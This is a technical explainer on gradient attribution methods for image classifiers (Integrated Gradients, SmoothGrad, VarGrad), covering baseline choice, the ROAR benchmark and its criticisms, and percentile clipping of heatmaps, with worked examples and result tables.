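With $m = 1$, the Riemann sum above contains only the image itself. If the baseline is also zero, the formula becomes $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, which is Gradient-Input. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) also treats the gradient method as this special case. In a ReLU network without biases, adding more steps from a zero baseline doesn't change the map, because scaling the image by a fraction $\alpha$ multiplies the class score by $\alpha$ and leaves the gradient unchanged. VGG-16 has biases, so its Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients maps can differ.

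The three-pixel example has the class score $2\min(x_1, 0.5) + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3^2$, the picture (1, 0, 1) and a black baseline. The pictures on the path are $(\alpha, 0, \alpha)$. The slope for pixel 1 is 2 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1. The slope for pixel 3 is $2\alpha$, which also averages 1. Both pixels change by 1 from the baseline, so both score 1. The slope for pixel 2 is 0.5 throughout, but the pixel doesn't change, so it scores 0.

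| Calculation | Pixel 1 (saturated) | Pixel 2 (black) | Pixel 3 (curved) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann sum, m = 1 (Gradient-Input) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Riemann sum, m = 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Trapezoidal rule, 5 intervals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact integral | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients recovers the saturated pixel's contribution and corrects the curved pixel's. The trapezoidal rule is exact with just five intervals, partly because the kink at 0.5 happens to fall midway between two sampled pictures.

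The completeness gap is zero in every row, even the two with wrong scores, so a small gap does not prove that $m$ is large enough. It is safer to also double $m$ and check whether the map changes. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out that the sum satisfies the sensitivity axiom only as $m$ grows without limit, so the axiom cannot show that a particular $m$ is large enough.

### What the baseline does to the map

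Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that contains no signal and gives a near-zero output. They warn that someone could invisibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. That photograph would meet the output requirement, but using it as the baseline could leave traces of the alteration in the map. They consider both a black image and random noise suitable, but expect black to give cleaner edges.

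The near-zero test makes sense for a probability, which is what they explain. Fel and colleagues explain the class score before softmax, where zero has no special meaning because adding the same number to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Their map therefore divides the rise in the class score from the baseline to the image among the pixels, and this rise need not be close to the image's class score.

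Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined the choice of baseline with Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. With a black baseline, their map of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour likewise leaves out the parts of an image that match it, so they tried several alternatives.

The maximum-distance baseline sets each colour value to the end of the range farther from the image's value. No pixel can match this baseline, but it represents missing information poorly because it preserves much of the photograph as a harsh negative. A blurred copy of the image represents missing detail better. It differs from the image mainly where a pixel differs from its neighbours, so the map highlights edges and fine texture more than smooth areas.

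A baseline of random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels match the image by chance and drop out of the map. Averaging the maps from many noise baselines fills these gaps. The baselines can also be photographs from the training set, and the method is then called expected gradients. Expected gradients needs more samples before the scores add up to the correct total. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also finds that it often scores irrelevant background too highly.

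The three-pixel example shows how much depends on the choice. All the scores below are exact.

| Baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Maximum distance (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average of the black and white maps | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

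The black pixel receives a negative score whenever the baseline is brighter than black, because darkening this pixel lowers the class score. With the grey baseline, pixel 1 again scores zero, since a fade that starts at 0.5 stays in the flat part of the function. Integrated Gradients therefore gives a saturated pixel a nonzero score only if the baseline lies outside the saturated range. Averaging the scores from the black and white baselines leaves neither the black pixel nor the saturated one at zero, but it halves the scores of pixels 1 and 3.

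Sturmfels and colleagues tested which baseline works best on photographs but declined to name one. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured the drop in the class score. Baselines made from training photographs or uniform noise mostly did best. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, so the result seems to depend on whether the baseline represents missing pixels the same way the test removes them. In a second test, they removed a box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines then did about the same, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because photographers put the object in the middle.

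They also warn against choosing by how a map looks. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the class, and trained a network that came to rely on that corner. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a convincing outline of the digit. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, although the resulting map looks wrong.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies state the assumptions behind a map, including its baseline and path.

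### Speckle from the path

Sturmfels and colleagues plotted Inception V4's output as the photograph faded in from black. The output rose early and then flattened, and the gradients were large at small values of $\alpha$. Much of the final map therefore comes from very dark versions of the photograph, which are unlike the network's training images.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines taken from the path itself, so some fades start from black and others from a half-bright image. The paper proves that this equals a single fade with weights that increase towards the image. If the starting points are spread evenly, the weight is $\alpha$. The dark pictures then matter less, but the attributions add up to the class score at the image minus its average along the path, instead of minus its value at the baseline. In the three-pixel example, the saturated pixel falls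 from 1 to 0.25 and the curved one from 1 to about 0.67, so the total is about 0.92.

Ordinary Integrated Gradients often produces speckled maps, even though it averages many gradients. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, attribute the speckling to the straight path, which introduces outlines, fine texture and noise at the same rate. They argue that networks react strongly to fine detail, so erratic gradients arise early and accumulate in the map. This explanation is plausible and fits the paper's maps of a water tower at successive steps, but a few examples can't establish that it is the main cause.

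Changing the path can help only where pixels interact. In the three-pixel example, each term contains only one pixel, so every path between the same end points gives the same scores. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the scores depend on the path. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each pixel a score of 1/2. If pixel 1 changes first, pixel 2 gets the full score of 1, because changing pixel 1 has no effect while pixel 2 is still zero.

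Guided IG, introduced in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021), uses the network's gradients to choose the path from the baseline to the image. At each step it changes the pixels with the smallest partial derivatives and leaves those with large derivatives for later, so the path avoids regions where the class score changes abruptly. In a published example, the map for a flower pot has less noise outside the pot. According to a proof in the appendix, the method also preserves symmetry, so useful bent paths can have this property as well as artificial ones.

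Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so it needs no black picture, and large shapes appear before texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues find that its maps concentrate on high-contrast outlines. Their method, Spectral IG, uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to break the difference between image and baseline into simple patterns ordered by strength. It adds the strongest patterns first, which are usually the broad shapes.

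They compared these methods on several networks, including VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, the combination used for the 2023 figure. The insertion test adds pixels in order of rank and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises, while the deletion test removes them and measures how quickly it falls. Most methods used 200 steps.

| Method (VGG-16, ImageNet) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
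|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-Input | 0.275 | 0.087 | 0.188 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.309 | 0.069 | 0.240 |
| Guided IG | 0.330 | 0.049 | 0.281 |
| Blur IG | 0.355 | 0.029 | 0.326 |
| Spectral IG | 0.411 | 0.037 | 0.374 |

Using 200 gradients instead of one improved the difference by about 0.05, and replacing the straight path improved it by a further 0.04 to 0.13. But the methods did not always rank in this order. With VGG-16 fine-tuned on pet breeds, Guided IG scored 0.471 and ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.526. On flower species, both Guided IG and Blur IG scored lower than ordinary Integrated Gradients. Blur IG also starts from a different baseline, so its results depend on the baseline as well as the path.

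In a comparison run by its inventors, Spectral IG had the largest difference for VGG-16 on all three collections. It took about 16 per cent longer than ordinary Integrated Gradients. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that their path reproduces as much of the image as possible with a limited number of patterns. They add that this does not guarantee a faithful map, and neither does the straight line.

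## SmoothGrad and VarGrad: the mean and the variance of gradients under noise

SmoothGrad and VarGrad compute gradients at copies of the image with random noise added, so they don't need the baseline where Integrated Gradients starts its path. SmoothGrad scores each pixel by the mean of its gradients over these copies, and VarGrad by their variance, so a pixel can score high on one map and zero on the other.

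### The SmoothGrad algorithm

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad as a remedy for speckled Saliency maps. Because the gradient can differ sharply between images that look identical, they replaced the gradient at one image with an average over its surroundings:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image. To every number in every copy, add a separate random value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
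3. Compute the gradient of the class score at each copy.
4. Average the $n$ gradients, entry by entry.

With $\delta_k$ for the noise in copy $k$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \delta_k)$$

Smilkov and colleagues compared noise levels on five ImageNet photographs of gazelles, using 50 copies per map. They got the best balance between a sharp map and the structure of the image when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, though the ideal level varied by picture. Adding copies made the maps smoother, but the researchers saw little change beyond 50. This is expected because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of $n$, so going from 50 copies to 200 only halves it. The SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps in the 2023 figure both use 100 copies and noise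 of 20 per cent.

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye whether SmoothGrad improved the maps. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the two objects better than the other methods.

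Adding noise to the training images also sharpened the maps, and adding noise both during training and when computing the maps gave the most coherent ones. Like the results with adversarial training, this suggests that at least part of the speckle comes from the network.

### The gradient of a blurred classifier

SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the classifier. The blur applies to the class score, not to the picture. At each image $x$, the blurred score is the original score averaged over all noisy copies of $x$:

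$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\,[f(x + \delta)]$$

Now brighten pixel $i$ of the image by a small amount $h$. Every noisy copy also becomes brighter by $h$ at that pixel, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes. With $e_i$ for the picture that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere,

$$\frac{\tilde f(x + h e_i) - \tilde f(x)}{h} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\frac{f(x + \delta + h e_i) - f(x + \delta)}{h}\right]$$

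As $h$ shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the partial derivative of the blurred score, and the right side becomes the mean partial derivative over the noisy copies. The limit on the right side holds for a ReLU network because its slopes are bounded and a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on a border between linear pieces.

The blur smooths the jumps in the gradient between neighbouring linear pieces. It also limits how fast the map can change as the image changes, which is why a sparsified version of SmoothGrad can be certified. But the map now describes the blurred classifier rather than the one people use. If the speckle in a Saliency map correctly describes the original network's sensitivity at that image, SmoothGrad removes accurate information to make the map easier to read. The network may also fail to recognise the object in some of the noisy copies.

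The identity holds only if the gradients are averaged with their signs. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +1 at half of the noisy copies and −1 at the other half. The signed average is 0, which matches the slope of the blurred score in that direction, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Taking the absolute value after averaging is fine, because it gives the size of the blurred score's gradient.

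Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They assumed that the class score has enough continuous derivatives and expanded SmoothGrad as a Taylor series, which begins

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_j^2}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right) + \dots$$

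This series is the standard expansion of a Gaussian blur. The added term lowers the gradient's peaks, where its second derivatives are negative, and raises its dips. Seo and colleagues' formula is therefore consistent with the blur identity, but they seem mistaken in finding no smoothing term in it.

### VarGrad and the second derivatives

The formula for VarGrad appears in an appendix to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which refers back to a workshop paper by four of the same researchers:

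$$\text{VarGrad}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \delta_k)\right)^2 - \left(\text{SmoothGrad}_i\right)^2$$

Seo and colleagues remark that even the original paper hardly discusses the principle behind it. A short calculation for weak noise makes clear what it measures. If the class score is smooth, the partial derivative at a noisy copy is approximately

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \delta) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(x)\,\delta_j$$

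The first term is the gradient at the image itself. It is the same for every copy, so it contributes nothing to the variance. The noise values $\delta_j$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, so the variances of the remaining terms add up:

$$\text{VarGrad}_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(x)\right)^2$$

Seo and colleagues proved a longer version with higher derivatives and concluded that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. This means that VarGrad, though computed from gradients, depends only on how the gradient changes around the image, not on its size at the image.

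VarGrad therefore gives a purely linear effect a score of zero, however strong the effect is. In $f = 100x_1 + x_2^2$, for example, pixel 1 dominates the class score, but its derivative is 100 at every noisy copy, so its VarGrad score is 0. Pixel 2 scores $4\sigma^2$. Interactions between pixels also contribute to the score. In the product $x_1x_2$, the derivative for each pixel is the value of the other, which varies with the noise, so both pixels score $\sigma^2$.

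In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside every linear piece, so the weak-noise formula gives zero almost everywhere. The variance comes entirely from copies that cross a kink into another piece. If a pixel's derivative jumps by $J$ at a kink and a fraction $p$ of the copies lies beyond it, the variance is $J^2p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the copies lie on each side. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise smooth, and note that networks can closely approximate smooth functions. But a network that closely matches a smooth function's values can still have very different second derivatives, so their series predicts the actual scores in such a network poorly.

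A high VarGrad score therefore means that the class score's sensitivity to the pixel varies widely when noise is added to the image. Such a pixel may matter a good deal to the classifier, but a high score doesn't guarantee it.

VarGrad maps also look sparser than SmoothGrad maps, partly because variance is in squared units. If one pixel's derivative fluctuates ten times as much as another's, its VarGrad score is a hundred times as high. A map of the standard deviation would rank the pixels in the same order but look less sparse.

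### All five methods on the three-pixel example

The example uses the class score $2\min(x_1, 0.5) + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3^2$ and the picture (1, 0, 1). Noise can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, and the same formula applies there.

With $\sigma = 0.2$, the derivative for the saturated pixel 1 is 2 if the noise darkens it below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The noise must lower the pixel by more than 2.5 standard deviations to do this, which has a probability of about 0.0062. The mean is therefore about 0.012, and the variance is $4 \cdot 0.0062 \cdot 0.9938$, or about 0.025. The derivative for pixel 2 is always 0.5, so its variance is 0. The derivative for pixel 3 is $2x_3$, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of $4\sigma^2 = 0.16$.

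| Method | Pixel 1 (saturated) | Pixel 2 (black) | Pixel 3 (curved) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Gradient-Input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3, then 1 and 2 tied |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 3 tied, then 2 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.5 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| VarGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.16 | 3, 1, 2 |
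| VarGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 2 |

SmoothGrad behaves much like Saliency here. The saturated pixel's score comes only from the few noisy copies dark enough to leave the flat region, and it would exceed the black pixel's score only if $\sigma$ were above about 0.74. VarGrad ranks the saturated pixel above the black one at both noise levels, because the slope at the black pixel is always 0.5 and so has zero variance. Integrated Gradients gives the same ranking, but there the black pixel scores zero because it equals the baseline.

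The table gives exact values, which both methods can only estimate from a finite number of copies. With 100 copies and $\sigma = 0.2$, there is a 54 per cent chance that no copy darkens pixel 1 below 0.5, in which case both methods give that pixel exactly zero. A kink that few copies reach can therefore be missing from one map and present in the next, even with the same network, image and settings.

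### Removing pixels and retraining the network

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to test whether such rankings identify the pixels that carry information about the class. The removal test in which Saliency did only as well as a random ranking on CIFAR-10 works in the same way.

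ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then retrains the network. If the ranking is good, the retrained network should have low accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). They replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. Their controls were random rankings and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

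They retrained because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail on them for that reason alone. When they removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

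The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained with only a tenth of the pixels remaining. The columns for the lowest-ranked tenth show the ROAR results, where lower is better. The columns for the highest-ranked tenth show the results of a reverse test, "keep and retrain", where higher is better. On unaltered pictures, accuracy was 66.7 per cent for Birdsnap and 84.5 per cent for Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, lowest tenth kept | Birdsnap, highest tenth kept | Food-101, lowest tenth kept | Food-101, highest tenth kept |
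|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Gradient, with sign | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 62.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| SmoothGrad, with sign | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

In the ROAR experiment, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than random rankings, and SmoothGrad did worst of the three even though it used 15 gradients per map. VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did far better than random, leaving accuracies of 10.4 and 11.1 per cent on ImageNet. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each gradient before averaging, was the default in the published SmoothGrad code, although the SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe it.

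### Why squaring made such a difference

Much of SmoothGrad's poor result comes from ranking pixels by their signed average gradients, which puts the most negative pixels in the lowest tenth. These can be just as informative as the most positive ones, since a dark object on a bright background tends to have negative gradients. When ROAR removes the positive pixels, the new network can still learn from the strongly negative ones. The table fits this explanation closely. With SmoothGrad, the highest and lowest tenths of the Birdsnap pixels gave almost the same accuracy, and both were within about two points of the accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

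Hooker and colleagues also tested squaring without noisy copies. Squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking the absolute value, so the squared gradient ranks them much as Saliency does. It moved the gradient and Integrated Gradients from worse than random to slightly better than random. The sign of the attributions can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random rankings, but not the much larger gains of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad.

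Squaring before averaging has a further effect, because opposite gradients no longer cancel. If a pixel's derivative is +3 at one copy and −3 at another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad both give it 9. The two squared methods are closely related in general:

$$\text{squared SmoothGrad}_i = \text{VarGrad}_i + (\text{SmoothGrad}_i)^2$$

Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad nearly coincide if a pixel's gradients fluctuate strongly around a mean close to zero. Hooker and colleagues report that this seems to be the case for many images. The three-pixel example doesn't meet this condition. With $\sigma = 0.2$, squared SmoothGrad gives the pixels about 0.025, 0.25 and 4.16, which is the same order as Saliency. The resemblance on real networks therefore depends on their gradients, which seem to consist mostly of fluctuation under noise.

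Hooker and colleagues also noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. They left explaining this to future work.

### Objections to the benchmark

Some limits of ROAR were clear from the start. The retrained network is not the one the map explains, and it can learn from information that the original ignored. Redundant pixels cause a related problem, because accuracy may not fall until the last copy of some information is removed. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated both ROAR's benefit and this limit on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. When they removed the features in the worst possible order, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until the twelve useless ones were gone. But it could also show no loss for a good ranking as long as duplicates of the removed features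 remained. They removed pixels at several levels partly to catch a sudden drop in accuracy once the duplicates were gone.

The main objection in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) is the sign problem. They proved that, under certain conditions, features with negative attributions become more useful for predicting the class once the features with positive attributions are removed. They also showed how a feature that raises a class score can correctly receive a negative attribution when the map explains the class probability, because the feature may raise the scores of other classes more.

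Their simplest remedy is to rank pixels by magnitude. In one comparison with Integrated Gradients, removing the 90 per cent of pixels with the largest magnitudes left accuracy 6 per cent below that of random removal, so the method no longer did worse than a random ranking. They also propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Because full retraining takes a lot of computation, they suggest adjusting only the network's last layer, which took about a hundredth of the computation when they used a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds.

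The comparison between SmoothGrad and VarGrad depends on whether the test removes or keeps pixels. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tenth of pixels on Birdsnap, accuracy was 64.6 per cent with SmoothGrad and 55.0 per cent with VarGrad. They considered the keeping test a weak way to tell methods apart, whereas Cai and colleagues consider it the more reliable of the two. VarGrad separates informative from uninformative pixels much better than SmoothGrad, since keeping only its lowest-ranked tenth gives low accuracy, but it doesn't select the most useful small set of pixels.

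A more serious objection is that the shape of the removed area affects the retrained network's accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two rankings that ignore the network, using bird photographs from the CUB-200 dataset. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each picture removed, the retrained networks reached 71.0 per cent accuracy for random pixels and 28.2 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, they reached 62.0 and 5.3 per cent. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it has much less information to use when a whole region is missing.

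The rectangle's results are close to VarGrad's on Birdsnap, which were 33.2 per cent with half the pixels removed and 9.2 per cent with nine tenths removed. The comparison is rough because the collections and networks differ, but it means that beating scattered random pixels is weak evidence that a ranking reflects the network. VarGrad removes compact regions, so a fair control would have to remove equally compact ones.

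Song and colleagues also give a small theoretical example in which the class depends only on the first of two pixels. One map ranks first whichever pixel the model relies on, while another always ranks pixel 1 first. The second map contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the class.

To test this in practice, researchers blurred the attribution maps or spread their local maxima, without using the network or the image. Such processing cannot add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons for blurring and 74 of 81 for spreading maxima. The comparisons covered three image collections, three removal levels and nine maps, including VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad. ROAD, a later version of the benchmark, had the same weakness, with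 scores improving in 78 of 81 comparisons for blurring and 76 of 81 for spreading maxima. Many of the improvements were small, and the counts don't show how much of VarGrad's advantage comes from compactness.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a smaller sign of this bias on CIFAR-10. The paper's method, InputIBA, scored slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers smoothed InputIBA's map.

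### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also train a network to rely on features they choose. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified the empty backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned to use them, and a good map should highlight the background.

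They measured how similar each map was to two reference maps, with 1 meaning identical. The first reference spread all importance evenly over the background. The second weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for that background without an animal.

| Method | Similarity to even background | Similarity to weighted background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.62 | 0.83 |
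| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Of the 15 methods in the study, VarGrad has almost the lowest similarity to the first reference and the highest to the second, probably because its maps are sparse. A few bright dots do not resemble an evenly bright region, even if every dot is in the right place, while two mostly dark maps can be very similar without being informative. This paper also describes squared SmoothGrad as the square of the averaged gradient, not the average of the squared gradients, so its result for that method may not apply to the version in the ROAR benchmark.

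SmoothGrad barely differs from the plain gradient on either reference. It also didn't clearly help the 54 participants in the study's experiment, who acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier from 1 to 5. With both gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. Some participants still recommended the classifier that relied on the background.

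## Percentile clipping: turning scores into a visible heatmap

Each of the five gradient methods produces an array of numbers, which software converts into colours for display. Smilkov and colleagues call this conversion "surprisingly nuanced" and warn that it can strongly affect the impression a map gives. Two pictures of the same array can look as if different methods produced them, and a viewer can't tell from the pictures which display choices caused the difference.

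### Five steps from scores to colours

The conversion usually involves these steps, though some programs swap the first two:

1. Keep the signs of the scores or take absolute values.
2. Merge the three colour channels into one score per pixel.
3. Clip the map, which means replacing every score beyond a chosen limit by the limit itself.
4. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 if they have signs.
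5. Assign a colour to each value.

Adding the color channels before taking the absolute value, instead of after, can change the scores. If a pixel has derivatives of 3, −3 and 2 for red, green and blue, the absolute values add up to 8, but the signed values add up to 2. Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining neural networks, adds the channels first and by default takes the absolute value afterwards, so it gives this pixel a 2. In that order, a pixel with derivatives of 4, −4 and 0 gets a zero, even though the class score would rise sharply if the pixel became redder and less green.

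Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, also consider merging the channels by their mean or their largest signed value. They studied networks that detect damage in barley grains and warn that the choice can change what a map means. Suppose a pixel's three scores are −5, −4 and 1. The largest value is 1, so the pixel looks like weak evidence for the class. The mean is about −2.7, so it looks like evidence against the class. The largest absolute value is 5, which makes the pixel prominent but doesn't show whether it is evidence for or against the class.

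Integrated Gradients scores are supposed to add up to a specific total, and summing each pixel's channel scores preserves that total. Averaging the channels produces the same heatmap, because the mean is a third of the sum at every pixel and rescaling removes that factor.

Fel and colleagues made the maps in their 2023 figure with Xplique, another open-source library. According to Xplique's *API* page, the library by default takes the largest channel value for Saliency and the mean for the other gradient methods. If Fel and colleagues kept these defaults, a pixel that is bright in the Saliency map could be dark in the SmoothGrad map only because its channels have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. Channels cannot cancel in the VarGrad map, since variances are never negative.

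Signed maps need a colour scale with a neutral centre, while unsigned maps need only a scale from dark to light. Julia-XAI, a group of explanation packages for the Julia programming language, shows gradients in greyscale and Gradient-Input in blue, white and red. The colours have no fixed meaning. Red marks pixels that raise the class score in the usual red-and-blue scheme, but it marks pixels that lower the score in Captum's signed maps, which run from red through white to green.

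### A few very large scores

Clipping is necessary because a few pixels have gradients far above the average. Smilkov and colleagues point out that researchers already knew this from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. These alterations exploit the few pixels to which the class score is most sensitive.

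A heavy-tailed distribution has many more very large values than a Gaussian distribution. If the signed scores of 10,000 pixels followed a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, the largest absolute score would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations, and the 99th percentile of the absolute scores would be about 2.6. Clipping the map at that percentile would make most pixels about one and a half times as bright, and the picture would look much the same. In a heavy-tailed map, the largest score can be a hundred times the 99th percentile.

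If the colour scale extends to an extremely high score, almost all the other scores fall into its darkest part. Smilkov and colleagues write that without a cap, maps "may end up almost entirely black". They found a cap at the 99th percentile sufficient and trace the practice to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's paper on Integrated Gradients. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) averages the channels and caps the extremes at the 99th percentile, crediting the same paper. It does this for only some of the methods it displays, so its figures include both capped and uncapped maps.

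For a map without negative scores, let $s_i$ be the merged score of pixel $i$ and $q_{99}$ the 99th percentile of all the scores in the map. The displayed value is

$$v_i = \frac{\min(s_i,\; q_{99})}{q_{99}}$$

Percentile clipping sets every score at or above the 99th percentile to 1 and divides every lower score by the 99th-percentile value. In a standard greyscale picture, a pixel with the resulting value $v_i$ gets the grey level $255\,v_i$, rounded to a whole number, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

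### A map of 10,000 pixels

In a made-up map of 100 by 100 pixels, 9,950 of the 10,000 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other 50 are spread evenly between 1 and 10.

Without clipping, the scale runs from 0 to 10. A score of 0.05, in the middle of the ordinary range, gets grey level 0.05 / 10 · 255, which rounds to 1. Even a score of 0.1 gets level 3. A viewer sees 50 dots of varying brightness on a black background, and any pattern among the other 9,950 pixels is invisible.

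The 99th percentile is the 9,900th score in ascending order, which is about 0.0995. With the cap at this value, a score of 0.05 gets grey level 128, halfway between black and white. The ordinary pixels now span the whole greyscale, so any pattern among them becomes visible.

Clipping makes scores of 0.1 and 10 both appear as pure white, though the second is a hundred times the first. The 50 outliers are half a per cent of the pixels but account for about 36 per cent of the map's total score. If the class score really is that sensitive to so few pixels, the clipped heatmap hides the most striking fact about the map.

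The cap also stops working if outliers make up more than 1 per cent of the pixels. Suppose there are 100 outliers instead of 50, again with scores between 1 and 10. The 99th percentile is then the highest ordinary score, 0.1, and the picture looks much as before. Adding just one more outlier raises the 99th percentile to 1, the lowest outlier score, and the grey level of a pixel with a score of 0.05 falls from about 128 to 13. With 150 outliers, the cap is about 4 and the same pixel has a grey level of 3, so the map is nearly black again.

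Clipping does not remove the extra sparseness that VarGrad maps get from their squared units. Suppose the made-up scores were standard deviations and VarGrad displayed their squares. The 99th percentile falls on the same pixel, where the score is now about 0.0099. The pixel that scored 0.05 now scores 0.0025, so its grey level drops from 128 to 64.

### Other limits and other meanings of "per cent"

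Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, a guide for its Vertex AI service, gives a sample configuration for Integrated Gradients with limits at the 70th and 99.9th percentiles. With a lower limit $q_{\text{low}}$ and an upper limit $q_{\text{high}}$, the usual formula becomes

$$v_i = \frac{\min(\max(s_i,\; q_{\text{low}}),\; q_{\text{high}}) - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}}$$

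The guide describes each setting as excluding the scores beyond it. Excluding the highest scores would remove the strongest pixels from the picture, so the upper limit presumably caps those scores instead.

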